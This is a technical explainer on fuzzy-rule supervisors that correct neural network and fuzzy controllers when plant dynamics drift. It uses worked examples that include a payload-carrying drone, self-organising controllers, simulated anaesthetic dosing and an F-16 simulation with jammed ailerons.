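# Fuzzy rules as a supervisor that corrects a neural network controller during operation

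## Learned controllers, changing dynamics and fuzzy rules

A fuzzy supervisor is a small set of if-then rules, usually written by an engineer who knows the machine, that runs beside a controller and corrects it when the machine stops responding as expected. In many newer systems, the controller is a neural network. Engineers add the rules because a network learns to control one particular machine, and that machine's behavior can change. For example, when a drone picks up a parcel in mid-air, the problem shows up mostly in its height.

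### A drone picks up a load

The drone is the plant, the control engineer's word for the machine or process being controlled. Suppose it has to hover at two metres. A sensor measures the actual height y, and the flight computer subtracts it from the desired height r to get the tracking error e = r − y. The controller uses the error to compute a control signal u, here the total thrust of the rotors. The drone rises or sinks, the sensor measures again, and the loop repeats, typically fifty or more times a second.

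The standard controller for such a loop is the PID controller, whose name comes from its three terms (proportional, integral, derivative):

u = P·e + I·∫e dt + D·ė

The proportional term acts in proportion to the present error. The integral term adds up past error, so it keeps growing while the drone stays too low. The derivative term responds to ė, the error's rate of change, and damps the motion. In *Fuzzy Control*, Passino and Yurkovich (1998) wrote that over 90% of controllers in operation are PID controllers, and that many of these loops need continual attention because they easily go out of tune.

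A Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone, weighs 31.5 grams and needs about 0.31 newtons of thrust to hover. If it picks up a load a quarter of its own weight, it needs 0.39 newtons. At pickup the controller still commands 0.31, so the drone sinks, and the proportional term P·e grows with the error. With only this term, the controller would leave the drone hovering too low, at the height where P·e supplies the missing 0.08 newtons. The integral term eventually corrects the height, but the three gains still suit the lighter drone, and each extra newton of thrust now produces a fifth less acceleration. This is an example of drift, a change in how the plant responds after its controller has been designed or trained.

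Drift in the plant matters for any controller based on a model of it. In *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control*, Leite, Škrjanc and Gomide (2025) warn that a significant mismatch between model and plant can severely degrade control and even destabilise it, however rigorous the design. *A Switched Adaptive Control Framework for Aerial Manipulators Under Dynamic Transitions* (2026) reports tests with drones that carry an arm, in which position errors jumped at each pickup. A controller with a precomputed model of the disturbance had the highest error peaks, and an adaptive one that treated the flight as a single, smoothly changing plant recovered slowly after each jump. *Boundary-layer control with unstructured uncertainties with application to adaptive autopilots* (2026) compares autopilots on an aircraft whose mass changes in flight from 2 kg to 1 kg or 4 kg. The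 adaptive design beat the PID autopilot by more than 36% on tracking cost. It also did better when the mass stayed constant, so drift explains only part of the gap.

### What a frozen network can and cannot do

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training. In reinforcement learning, where a simulated drone earns reward for flying well, it is usually called a policy. Engineers normally pre-train the network, freeze its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and load it onto the drone. In its simplest form, the frozen network is a fixed function from current measurements to thrust. It still reacts to the tracking error, much as a proportional term does, but it cannot change that reaction, so for the same height and speed it gives the same thrust with or without the parcel.

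Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of added weight on a real Crazyflie. They trained a policy in simulation without disturbances, attached weights to the drone before take-off and had it hover. The root-mean-square position error was 0.074 m with no load, 0.101 m with 15% extra mass and 0.160 m with 25%. The error grew because the thrust was too low and the drone sagged. They also trained a policy under random forces, a common way to make a policy tolerate a wide range of conditions. That policy oscillated so badly on the unloaded drone that they did not test it with added weight.

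What worked was an extra network that estimates the outside forces on the drone from its recent motion and motor signals, and passes the estimate to the policy. With it the error stayed between 0.024 and 0.030 m at every load, although the weights of both networks stayed frozen in flight. (The system also keeps a running sum of the altitude error, which is the integral term of a PID controller in all but name. A version that received the true forces instead of an estimate did nearly as well, so the running sum is probably not the main reason for the improvement.)

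A frozen network can sometimes respond to drift, although it is often said that it cannot. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained one policy of only 2,084 parameters to imitate a thousand teachers, each an expert on a different simulated quadrotor. The policy is recurrent, meaning that part of its output feeds back as input at the next step, and this memory holds information about how the drone has responded to recent commands. The policy flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, without retraining. *MAVEN* (2026) describes a similar policy that flew one course three times, with the drone weighing 330, 440 and 550 g. The experimenters added magnets to the drone between runs as it hovered.

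Memory alone is not enough, though. The policy that sagged in the Crazyflie tests was also recurrent, but its training included no disturbances. At best, a frozen network can compensate for the kinds of change its training covered, so the case for a supervisor is strongest for changes that nobody thought to simulate.

### Why a network that goes on learning can become unstable

The other option is online training, in which the weights keep changing while the network is in use. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) reports flights in which a quadrotor carried a payload equal to 35% of its own mass while a neural model of its motion updated itself from incoming data. Position error was 21% lower on a figure-eight path and 26% lower on a circle than in the same flights without updating.

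Online training puts a second feedback loop around the first, and that loop can be unstable in its own right. An early example is the MIT rule of 1958, which moves a controller parameter θ in the direction that shrinks the error:

dθ/dt = −k·e·∂e/∂θ

Here k is the learning rate. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) recount in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* that engineers soon found that the rule can become unstable, especially when the adjustment lags behind the measurement.

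A simple example shows why. Suppose a single weight sets the thrust, the error is the amount by which that weight is too low, and each step adds k times the error to the weight. With k = 1.2, an error of 1 becomes −0.2, then 0.04, and continues to shrink toward zero. If each measurement arrives one step late, the same k produces errors of 1, 1, −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52 and 1.91, and the swings keep growing. The rule and the data are as good as before, but each correction is based on an error that has already changed.

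Real plants have such lags in their motors, sensors and flexible parts. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, note that aggressive learning acts as high gain, which can drive actuators to their limits and excite motions that the designers left out of the model. Stability proofs helped only partly. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, adaptive laws with such proofs still turned out, in the early 1980s, to lack robustness against outside disturbances and unmodelled dynamics.

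The best-known flight trials had mixed results. Between 2006 and 2008, NASA flew a modified F-15B fighter with a neural network that learned in flight, and compared it with the same control system without the network. Emami and colleagues report better pitch control in the tests of structural damage. In the tests of control-surface faults, results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch to occasional roll oscillations fed by the pilot's own inputs. The engineers later added a term that shrinks the weights during learning and dead zones in which learning stops, and the 2009 results were markedly better.

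A network in training also needs something to learn from. Nobody knows the correct thrust during flight, so designers use substitutes such as the tracking error or the output of a simpler baseline controller. Expert knowledge is another possible substitute. An experienced pilot cannot give the right thrust in newtons, but can say that a drone which is too low and still sinking needs much more. Fuzzy rules can turn such a statement into a number.

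### Fuzzy sets, rules and a worked example

An ordinary set has a sharp boundary. If "cold" means below 18 °C, then 17.9 °C is cold and 18.1 °C is not, and the output of a heater that depends on the word will change abruptly at 18 °C. Fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, allow partial membership. A membership function μ gives, for every number, the degree from 0 to 1 to which the word fits. In an example from Babuška's *Knowledge-Based Control Systems* (2010), a temperature of 20 °C is "high" to degree 0.4 and "medium" to degree 0.2. These degrees are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. The designer chooses the shape of each membership function, and Babuška concedes that in engineering the choice is rather arbitrary.

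A fuzzy rule connects such words, as in "if the error is large, then the heating is strong." Lee (1990), in *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems*, lists the steam-engine controller that Mamdani and Assilian built in 1974 among the milestones of the field, and divides a fuzzy controller into four parts. The first scales the measurements and converts them into words, the second stores the definitions and rules, and the third, inference, applies the rules. The fourth, defuzzification, converts the result into one number, since a heater or a rotor needs a definite command.

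Take a room with one input, the temperature error e (desired minus actual), and two rules:

- If e is small, then heating is gentle.
- If e is large, then heating is strong.

Suppose "small" has degree 1 up to 1 °C and falls linearly to 0 at 5 °C, while "large" rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the same range. If the room is 2 °C too cold, e is small to degree 0.75 and large to degree 0.25, so both rules apply at once.

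The quickest way to a number is a weighted mean. If gentle heating stands for 200 W and strong heating for 1,000 W, the output is

(0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 1,000) / (0.75 + 0.25) = 400 W.

Mamdani's method treats the outputs as fuzzy sets too. Let "gentle" have degree 1 at 200 W and 0.5 at 0 and 400 W, and let "strong" have degree 1 at 1,000 W and 0.5 at 800 and 1,200 W. Inference then cuts each output set off at the degree to which its rule applies, and combines the two by keeping the larger degree at each power level:

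| Heating (W) | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, cut at 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong, cut at 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Combined | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The usual defuzzification method takes the centre of gravity of the bottom row, which is the sum of each power times its degree, divided by the sum of the degrees. That gives 1,100 / 2.5 = 440 W. This is 40 W higher than the weighted mean because cutting lowers the "strong" set but leaves it as wide as before, so it counts for 30% of the total instead of 25%. With either method, the output changes gradually as the room warms, whereas a sharp boundary between "small" and "large" would switch the heater by 800 W.

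The arithmetic is the same for a drone, except that most rule tables take two inputs, e and ė, and a supervisor often outputs a correction Δu to another controller's command. The arithmetic does not ensure that the rules are right. Passino and Yurkovich ask whether an expert will have experienced every situation that disturbances and plant changes can cause, and whether the expert can realistically foresee instability in the loop. These questions matter more when the rules are meant to handle the unexpected.

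### Four ways to intervene

A supervisor can act on a controller at four points. In the table, n is the network's output, θ denotes the controller's adjustable parameters, and s is the output of a second controller.

| Intervention | In symbols | When the action changes |
|---|---|---|
| Add a correction to the action | u = n + Δu | At that instant |
| Supply a target for retraining | train n towards n + Δu | As the weights change |
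| Change the controller's parameters | θ becomes θ + Δθ | From the next computed action |
| Hand control to another controller | u = s instead of u = n | At that instant |

Only an added correction or a handover changes the action immediately. Retraining and parameter changes alter the controller, so they affect the plant only through the actions it computes afterwards. The delay is one sample for a simple gain but may be many for a network, depending on the learning rate, which cannot be raised freely for the reasons above. *Online Deep Learning for Improved Trajectory Tracking of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2019) uses fuzzy rules to retrain a quadcopter's network in flight.

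Fuzzy supervisors are classically used to adjust a controller's parameters. Babuška describes a 40-litre fermenter tank in which an outlet valve regulates air pressure, and the pressure responds differently at different valve openings. A fuzzy supervisor reads the valve position every five seconds and sets the gains of an ordinary proportional-integral controller. The gains are P = 190 and I = 150 when the opening is small and fall to P = 140 and I = 50 when it is very big, with blended values in between. The supervisor does not command the valve directly, which Passino and Yurkovich regard as typical because a supervisor's outputs mostly change a controller and seldom command the plant. Rules that add a correction Δu directly to a neural network's output are therefore supervisors in a somewhat looser sense.

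Their example of a handover is a flexible two-link robot arm. No single controller suited every movement, so the supervisor picked one according to the movement the user commanded. This worked until someone attached a payload to the end of the arm. The supervisor had no basis for choosing differently because nothing measured the payload directly. The drone has the same problem. Without a scale on board, its rules have to detect the parcel from the tracking error.

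The second controller can be a simple, well-analysed and trusted controller rather than a specialist. It should behave predictably in difficult conditions, even if it performs worse than the network in favourable ones. Leite and colleagues recommend such a conservative fallback for the early stages of online learning, when a controller that builds itself from scratch is most dangerous.

### A supervisor is not a neuro-fuzzy network

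Many controllers in the literature are called "neuro-fuzzy", a name that can be confusing because a neuro-fuzzy network is a single object. Its first layer computes membership degrees, its second multiplies them to find how far each rule applies, and the remaining layers compute the weighted mean of the rule outputs. Babuška shows that an ordinary fuzzy model drawn in this way has the layered structure of a neural network, so gradient descent by backpropagation, the standard training method for networks, can tune the centres and widths of its membership functions.

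A fuzzy supervisor keeps its rules in a table outside the neural network it corrects. The network stores what it has learned in weights that nobody can read as rules, while the table can stay as the expert wrote it during training. This separation matters to anyone who wants to use the rules as a check, because in a neuro-fuzzy network training changes the rules themselves and can shift a membership function until "about zero" no longer includes zero.

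## The self-organising controller: a table that corrects another set of rules

Procyk and Mamdani introduced the self-organising controller in *A linguistic self-organizing process controller* (1979). It has two layers of fuzzy rules. The lower layer is an ordinary fuzzy controller that turns the error and its change into a control signal. The upper layer is a second rule table that takes the same two inputs and outputs a correction to the lower rules. It therefore intervenes by changing the controller's parameters, which here are the rules.

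This design is attractive because the lower rules need not be good at first. Tzafestas (1994), in *Fuzzy systems and fuzzy expert control*, explains that an engineer supplies a crude first set from experience and the upper table improves it while the plant runs. Some later versions start with no lower rules. Ehtiawesh (2016), in *Investigations into New Algorithms for Self-Organising Fuzzy Logic Control*, lists uses including controlling the water level in two connected tanks, teaching a car to park, controlling the attitude of a flexible satellite and dosing drugs under anaesthesia. Several of these were done only in simulation.

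### The table of 1979

Engineers usually call the upper table the performance-index table. A controller that improves itself needs a measure of its performance, but a total such as the squared error over a whole run is hard to trace back to single actions. Procyk and Mamdani therefore judged performance at each moment separately. They assumed that a control engineer has a definite picture of the kind of response he will tolerate, according to Saghir and Bagheri Shouraki (2011) in *Self-Organizing Adaptive Network-based Fuzzy Intelligent Controller (SOANFIC)*.

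Two scaling factors first convert the error and its change into whole numbers from −6 to 6. The table then gives a correction, also between −6 and 6. The extract below, from the version that Tzafestas prints, covers outputs below the target. The corrections for outputs above the target are the same with a minus sign.

| Steps below target | Returning at 4–6 | Returning at 2 | Returning at 1 | Steady | Receding at 4 | Receding at 6 |
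|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A zero means the present state is acceptable and the rules can stay as they are. An output that is four steps too low and not moving gets the full correction of 6, while one that is equally low but returning fast gets none. At the greatest distance from the target, any movement back towards it gets a zero, presumably because the target has just jumped and nothing better is possible yet. Every fast return also gets a zero, even close to the target, and the table corrects overshoot only after the output has crossed the target and is moving away on the other side.

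Saghir and Bagheri Shouraki read the zeros as a rough diagonal band, on which

e + τ·ė = 0, so that e(t) = e(0)·exp(−t/τ).

On this reading the table pushes the plant towards a smooth exponential return in which the error shrinks by 63% every τ seconds. The time constant τ is the ratio of the two scaling factors (the one for the change in error divided by the one for the error), so an engineer who adjusts those factors is also choosing how fast the plant should recover. The formula is stricter than the printed table, which accepts faster returns as well. It does allow a short replacement for the whole grid, in which γ is a learning rate and T the time between samples:

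correction = γ·(e + τ·ė)·T

The numbers in the original table were chosen rather than derived. Saghir and Bagheri Shouraki describe performance tables of this kind as handmade, by trial and error. They point out that small corrections need many repetitions before the rules are useful, while large ones get there sooner but may make the learning unstable.

### One cycle of correction

At every sample the controller goes through four steps.

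1. It measures the output, computes the error and its change, and stores both in a memory together with the control signal it sends.
2. It looks up the correction p in the performance-index table.
3. It converts p, which concerns the output, into a change r in the control signal.
4. It finds the rule that acted m samples earlier and changes that rule's output to the old control signal plus r.

The third step needs a small model of the plant. If M is the amount by which one unit of control signal changes the output over one sample, then r = p/M. For a plant with one input and one output, designers normally set M to 1 and rely on the scaling factors and the learning to compensate for the inaccuracy. With several inputs and outputs, each input may affect every output, so M becomes a matrix and r = M⁻¹p. Tzafestas notes that the entries of M can be difficult to obtain while the plant is running.

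Suppose a drone's lower table gave one step of extra thrust when the drone was slightly low and steady. Some samples later, the drone is hovering two steps below its target. The performance-index table gives a correction of 2, which is added to the earlier rule, so the drone will get three steps of extra thrust the next time it is slightly low and steady.

Replacement is less tidy with fuzzy rules, because several rules overlap at any one point. Procyk and Mamdani's method removes the link between the recorded state and the recorded action, and adds a link from the same state to the corrected action. Saghir and Bagheri Shouraki object that this replaces each rule with three new ones at every sample, so the controller also needs a routine for removing redundant rules. Many later versions keep a grid with one rule per cell and overwrite the cell.

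Yamazaki and Sugeno (1984), in *Self-Organising Fuzzy Controller*, revised the early design to overcome three other faults: its output cycled, it settled poorly, and it learned its rules inefficiently. They also report that good settings for the revised controller depended little on the plant's parameters, unlike those of a proportional-integral controller. This would be useful if the plant drifted.

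### Finding the action that caused the error

The fourth step depends on m, the number of samples between an action and its effect. Deciding which past action to correct is called credit assignment, and an error in m can ruin an otherwise sound table.

In a simple example, a water heater sits at one end of a pipe and a thermometer at the other. The water enters at 20 °C, each heater step adds 5 °C, and the heated water takes three samples to reach the thermometer. The target is 40 °C, which needs heater step 4. The lower controller starts with three crude rules: use step 6 if the water is too cold, step 4 if it is about right, and step 2 if it is too hot. To keep the arithmetic short, the upper layer uses only the error and corrects by one heater step for every 5 °C of error.

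| Sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water with m = 3 (°C) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Water with m = 1 (°C) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

With m = 3, the rules stay unchanged until the first heated water arrives at sample 3. It is 10 °C too hot, so the controller lowers the output of the rule that acted at sample 0, "too cold", from 6 to 4. At sample 6 the water is 10 °C too cold because of the "too hot" rule that acted at sample 3, so the controller raises that rule's output from 2 to 4. All three rules now give step 4, and the water stays at 40 °C from sample 9.

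At samples 1 and 2 the thermometer still shows 20 °C, so with m = 1 the controller raises the "too cold" rule from 6 to 10 and then to 14, although its first action was already too strong. At sample 4 the water reaches 70 °C. The "too cold" rule caused this at sample 1, but the controller corrects the "too hot" rule, which acted at sample 3. That rule had just turned the heater down, and the controller now reduces the rule's output to zero. The overheating continues, and the swings grow.

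The stored action matters as much as the delay. In the earlier thrust example, the late measurement made the errors swing ever wider because each correction was added to a weight that had already changed. If the controller instead adds the correction to the value that was in use when the error arose, the same learning rate gives errors of 1, 1, −0.2, −0.2, 0.04 and 0.04. The self-organising controller can therefore handle delayed feedback, provided that the delay is known and a single action caused the error.

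Neither condition can be relied on. Saghir and Bagheri Shouraki complain that the method always needs the plant's time lags, and that it corrects a single past sample when several may have contributed. The temperature of a thick-walled oven, for instance, depends on many minutes of heating. The delay can also drift. If the pump in the water example slows down, the right m changes, and the layer meant to handle changes in the plant starts correcting the wrong rules. One remedy is to compensate for the delay with an idealised model of the process, as *Fuzzy Self-Organizing Control of Environmental Temperature Chamber* (1994) describes for a real chamber with dead time. This requires some of the modelling that the method was meant to avoid.

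### A relative of the MIT rule

In *Adaptation in the fuzzy self-organising controller*, Jantzen and Poulsen (2003) put a simplified form of the performance measure into a loss function and showed that the MIT rule of 1958 then gives an update similar to the self-organising controller's.

The connection takes only a few lines. Let p = e + τ·ė and let the loss be ½p². For a parameter θ, the MIT rule gives

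dθ/dt = −k·p·∂p/∂θ.

If raising θ always raises the output, and so lowers p, by about the same amount, then ∂p/∂θ is a negative constant and the rule becomes dθ/dt = k′·p with a positive k′. This is the correction formula from above, with k′ as the learning rate. Setting M to 1 makes the same assumption. On a plant where more control signal sometimes lowers the output, the corrections would make the rules worse at those times.

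Jantzen and Poulsen ran two simulations of plants under proportional control, in which the gain adapted to a specified behaviour. A gain is a single number, much simpler than a table of rules, but the result still places the self-organising controller within ordinary adaptive control. There is therefore no reason to expect its fuzzy wording to protect it from the instabilities engineers found in the MIT rule.

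How well self-organisation works depends heavily on the plant, as an earlier simulation shows. In *Fuzzy Self-Organising Control Of A Pendulum Problem* (1999), Olivares and Jantzen tried to keep a ball balanced on a curved track carried by a moving cart, with one controller for the cart and another for the ball. A simplified adjustment mechanism worked on the cart controller but failed on the ball controller. This is probably because there is little time to correct the rules once the ball begins to roll off the top of the curve, while the cart's position can still be corrected after the rules improve.

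Saghir and Bagheri Shouraki trained a related controller, with a neuro-fuzzy network as its lower layer, to balance a simulated inverted pendulum from scratch. It first stabilised the pendulum after 46 rounds of training, but the response was still unsatisfactory, and they continued to 250 rounds. A drone that has just picked up a parcel couldn't learn this way, because it gets only one attempt, whereas a simulated pendulum can fall over as often as necessary.

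### Dosing a muscle relaxant in simulation

During surgery, patients receive a drug that relaxes their muscles to a chosen degree. A controller can set the infusion rate from the measured relaxation, but patients differ, and the drug acts slowly. In *Self-Organising Fuzzy Logic Control with a New … Supervisory Layer*, Ehtiawesh and Mahfouf (2014) used a mathematical model of a patient to compare a fixed performance-index table with one that changes while the controller runs.

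In the model, the slowest stage of the drug's action has a time constant of 34.4 minutes. An S-shaped curve then converts the concentration in the blood into relaxation. The curve is about 2.6 times as steep at 65% relaxation as at 85%, so a small change in concentration has a much larger effect at 65%. The target moved from 85% to 65% and back, so the controller had to work at both levels. The controller measured and acted once a minute.

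Both versions of the upper table had 25 cells, one for each pairing of five words for error with five for change in error. In the adjustable version, each cell started with five randomly chosen candidate corrections. The search method, particle swarm optimisation, normally tries every candidate and moves them towards the best. A patient can receive only one dose at a time, so the controller tried one candidate and estimated the merits of the other four. It extrapolated the error a few steps ahead and classed the result as satisfactory, overshooting or moving away. It then rewarded or penalised the untried candidates according to their distance from the one it had used.

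The table gives the accumulated absolute error and the number of lower rules that each version created.

| Test | Error, fixed table | Error, adjustable table | Rules, fixed | Rules, adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patient model | 423.5 | 345.8 | 21 | 15 |
| 10% disturbance | 446.4 | 371.0 | 23 | 19 |
| Changed patient model | 434.3 | 360.4 | 22 | 16 |

The adjustable table cut the error by 18% on the original model and by a similar percentage in the other two tests. After the disturbance, the version with the fixed table missed its target for nearly 150 minutes.

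Ehtiawesh's thesis, which repeats and extends the work, makes the advantage look less certain. For the disturbance test, it reports errors of 513.6 and 345.8 and says the fixed table was off target for nearly 350 minutes, although the plotted run ended 250 minutes after the disturbance. The 345.8 is also identical to the figure without any disturbance, which suggests a copying error. Under six other choices of scaling factors, accumulated error ranged from 424 to 811 with the fixed table and from 386 to 397 with the adjustable one. This is good evidence that the adjustable table is less sensitive to tuning. But a brief large deviation may matter more to a patient in surgery than a long small one, and on squared error, which gives large deviations more weight, the fixed table did better in four of the six cases.

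### What is lost when the expert's table can change

Ehtiawesh and Mahfouf say that most applications had left the performance-index table practically unchanged since 1979 because it is difficult to design. Lu and Mahfouf (2005), in *A New Efficient Self-Organising Fuzzy Logic Control (SOFLC) Algorithm*, had similarly complained that engineers expected one table to suit any plant with second-order, overdamped behaviour (one that settles without oscillating), and found it hard to alter either single cells or blocks of them. This is awkward for a method whose appeal is expert knowledge, because an engineer who copies the table for a satellite or a patient adopts Procyk and Mamdani's idea of a good response and fits only the scaling factors to the new plant.

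Making the table adjustable solves that problem but creates two others. An anaesthetist can read a fixed table's 25 corrections before the controller is connected to a patient, and object to any that look dangerous. Random starting values can't be checked this way, and the first corrections to the dosing rules are partly a matter of chance. A fixed table also applies the same standard throughout, whereas an adjustable table may stop issuing corrections either because the lower rules have become good or because it has learned to give small numbers.

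Some of the designer's judgement remains in the test that classes each response as satisfactory, overshooting or moving away. This test is much coarser than a table, and the controller applies it to extrapolated measurements. Lu and Mahfouf, who used a genetic algorithm instead of the particle swarm, found that their controller lost the target altogether when they added 5% noise to the output. The noise corrupted the change in error, so the controller's inferences from it were wrong. They restored control by fitting a smooth curve through recent measurements, and Ehtiawesh had to do the same with a window of 20 samples. A table that learns from the plant needs protection from bad measurements because they can change the standard used to correct the rules, as well as the rules themselves.

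An engineer can fit the supervisor to a new plant without letting its table learn. Ehtiawesh describes a 1996 design by Layne and Passino in which the engineer specifies a reference model, a small simulation of how the plant should respond. The upper layer uses the difference between the plant's response and the model's as its error, so the engineer can change the desired response without rewriting the table.

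## Expert rules over an adapting F-16 flight controller

A damaged machine may no longer be able to respond as its reference model requires. Kwong, Passino and colleagues (1995), in *Expert supervision of fuzzy learning systems for fault tolerant aircraft control*, studied this problem on a simulated F-16 whose control surfaces jam in flight. In their design, a learning layer rewrites the flight controller's fuzzy rules, and a supervisor above it uses expert rules to change how that layer learns and what performance it aims for. Two of the researchers, Passino and Yurkovich, describe the study in detail in their book.

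### How the learning layer works

The lower part is a fuzzy model reference learning controller. Layne and Passino developed it in *Fuzzy Model Reference Learning Control* (1996) to fix two weaknesses of the 1979 self-organising controller. The older controller's performance table could express little more than a compromise between a fast response and a small overshoot, and turning its corrections into control signals required a mathematical model of the plant. They replaced the table with a reference model and the mathematical model with a second set of fuzzy rules.

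At every sample the learning layer goes through four steps.

1. The reference model receives the same command as the plant and computes the output yₘ that the plant ought to have.
2. The layer subtracts the actual output to get yₑ = yₘ − y, and works out how fast yₑ is changing.
3. A rule table called the fuzzy inverse model converts these two numbers into p, the amount by which the earlier control signal should have been different.
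4. The layer finds the rules that produced that signal and adds p to their outputs.

An ordinary model predicts the output from the control signal. The inverse model works backwards, from a desired change in output to a change in the signal, and the engineer needs to know only roughly how large that change should be and in which direction. The typical table that Layne and Passino print has 121 cells, but a single line reproduces all of them:

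p = 0.2·(i + j), limited to the range from −1 to 1

Here i and j index the eleven linguistic values of yₑ and of its rate of change, from −5 to 5. This is nearly the self-organising controller's formula, e + τ·ė, but the error is measured from the reference model instead of the final target. For a ship whose heading decreases as the rudder angle increases, every sign in the table is reversed.

Suppose two rules produced the last action, one applying to degree 0.25 with an output of 1 and the other to degree 0.75 with an output of 3. Their weighted mean is 2.5. If p is 0.5, the outputs become 1.5 and 3.5, and the controller's output for the same state rises to 3.0, an increase of exactly p. With the usual triangular membership functions, at most four of the controller's 121 rules apply at once, so the other rules' learned outputs don't change. Like the 1979 controller, the method depends on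 knowing how many samples separate an action from its effect.

In a simulation of a cargo ship, Passino and Yurkovich started with every rule output at zero, and the heading still stayed within 1° of the reference model's. They warn that this result is not guaranteed. In some applications they made the controller unstable, especially when they set the learning gain, which multiplies p, too high.

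### A rolling manoeuvre with jammed ailerons

An F-16 rolls mainly with its ailerons, the hinged surfaces on its wings. It can also roll by moving the left and right halves of its horizontal tail in opposite directions, which engineers call differential elevator. The normal control law uses the tail a quarter as strongly as the ailerons. The designers replaced the part of the law that computes these two commands with a fuzzy controller and set its rules to behave almost identically, so learning started from a good flight controller.

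The test manoeuvre begins with a command to roll at 60° per second for one second. A nine-second 3 g pull-up follows. During the pull-up, at 4.5 seconds, the aircraft has to roll the other way at the same rate for 1.8 seconds, and at 11.5 seconds it rolls in the first direction again. The simulation blends five linear models of the F-16 according to the angle of attack, at constant speed and altitude. It also includes actuator lag and limits on how far and how fast the actuators can move.

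The ailerons jammed after one second, when they first reached their largest deflection in the manoeuvre. With the learning layer alone, the differential elevator on the tail took over from them, moving between −1.3° and 10° around an offset of about 4.5° that cancelled the effect of the jammed ailerons. The aircraft's responses eventually matched those of an undamaged F-16, but for about the first nine seconds its roll rate and roll angle were clearly worse.

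A higher learning gain might have shortened this period, but the designers had already chosen 0.1, near the top of the 0.05 to 0.11 range in which they found the response acceptable. Another option is to use fixed fuzzy rules while a new control law is being prepared. Ho and Balakrishnan (1995), in *Fuzzy Logic in Restructurable Flight Control Systems*, simulated a jet fighter that had lost part of its right tail surface and some of its aileron and rudder power. Their fuzzy controller stabilised it without information about the aircraft's parameters.

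### What the supervisor changes when it detects a failure

Without a supervisor, the learning layer tries to make a damaged aircraft fly like an undamaged one. Kwong's team reasoned that a pilot would not expect this and that an easier target would allow faster learning. In their first supervised version, a detection system reports that an actuator has failed but not how badly. The supervisor then changes four settings.

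| Setting | Before the failure | After detection |
|---|---|---|
| Damping of the reference model, ζ | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Natural frequency of the reference model, ωₙ (rad/s) | 14.14 | 10 |
| Learning gain | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Output gain for the differential elevator | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The first two settings define the desired roll rate yₘ for a commanded roll rate r:

ÿₘ + 2ζωₙ·ẏₘ + ωₙ²·yₘ = ωₙ²·r

With the new values, the desired roll rate takes about 0.39 seconds to reach 90% of the command, up from 0.23 seconds. This slower target alone let the designers raise the learning gain to 0.6. They could instead have quadrupled the output gain for the differential elevator, since the learning layer would have had to strengthen that surface anyway. They made a moderate amount of each change and found that almost any mixture worked about as well.

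Kwong and colleagues call the system "performance adaptive" because the performance it aims for depends on the failure. In this version, the supervisor uses one ordinary if-then rule, not a fuzzy one, to change all four settings based on whether a failure has been reported.

When the supervisor was given the time of the failure, the aircraft oscillated less in the first nine seconds and the differential elevator was used more. But the roll angle had a larger lasting error, which Passino and Yurkovich attribute to the slower reference model. A half-second delay in detecting the failure made little difference.

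When the supervisor also had exact information about the jammed position, no noticeable oscillation remained. The last version used a fuzzy estimator to infer the time and size of the failure from the aircraft's measured inputs and outputs. It did essentially as well as the version with exact information. Passino and Yurkovich compare the versions by their plotted responses and give no error totals, so it is clear which versions did better but not by how much.

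The version that received only the failure time also assumed that the detector never gives a false alarm. After a false alarm, the supervisor would slow the rolls of a healthy aircraft, double the tail's contribution while the ailerons still worked, and triple the learning gain. Passino and Yurkovich ask whether normal variation in the aircraft could trigger such alarms, and whether the method can handle simultaneous or intermittent failures. They consider the design far from a practical solution and want flight tests before anyone relies on it.

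### When the remaining surfaces reach their limits

A more serious problem appears if the ailerons jam near full deflection. The tail has less power to roll the aircraft than the ailerons do, so the differential elevator reaches its limit and the aircraft still rolls too slowly. The learning layer responds to the remaining error by increasing a command that the tail can't carry out, and the system becomes unstable. (The integral term of a PID controller can build up in a similar way when an actuator is at its limit.)

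The designers added a supervisor rule that stops updating the relevant fuzzy controller when any actuator is at its limit. To test it, they fixed the differential elevator at 85% of its maximum deflection, so the ailerons had to compensate. With only the learning layer, the response was extremely oscillatory. With the new rule, the roll angle behaved reasonably well, although the roll rate still oscillated and lagged behind the command in one direction. The aircraft's sideslip angle peaked at 2.6°.

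The rule prevents harmful learning, but it also interrupts useful learning, and the designers attribute the remaining errors to these interruptions. Adding the other supervisory changes made little difference because the ailerons could not move any further. When the surface jammed at 100% of its deflection, the aircraft could no longer follow the manoeuvre as the reference model specified.

### A simpler supervisor on a real robot

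The F-16 study was done entirely in simulation, but Passino and Yurkovich report tests of the same learning method on the real two-link robot arm whose earlier supervisor could not handle an added payload. With a 30-gram mass at the end of the arm, the learning controller damped vibrations much better than a fixed fuzzy controller.

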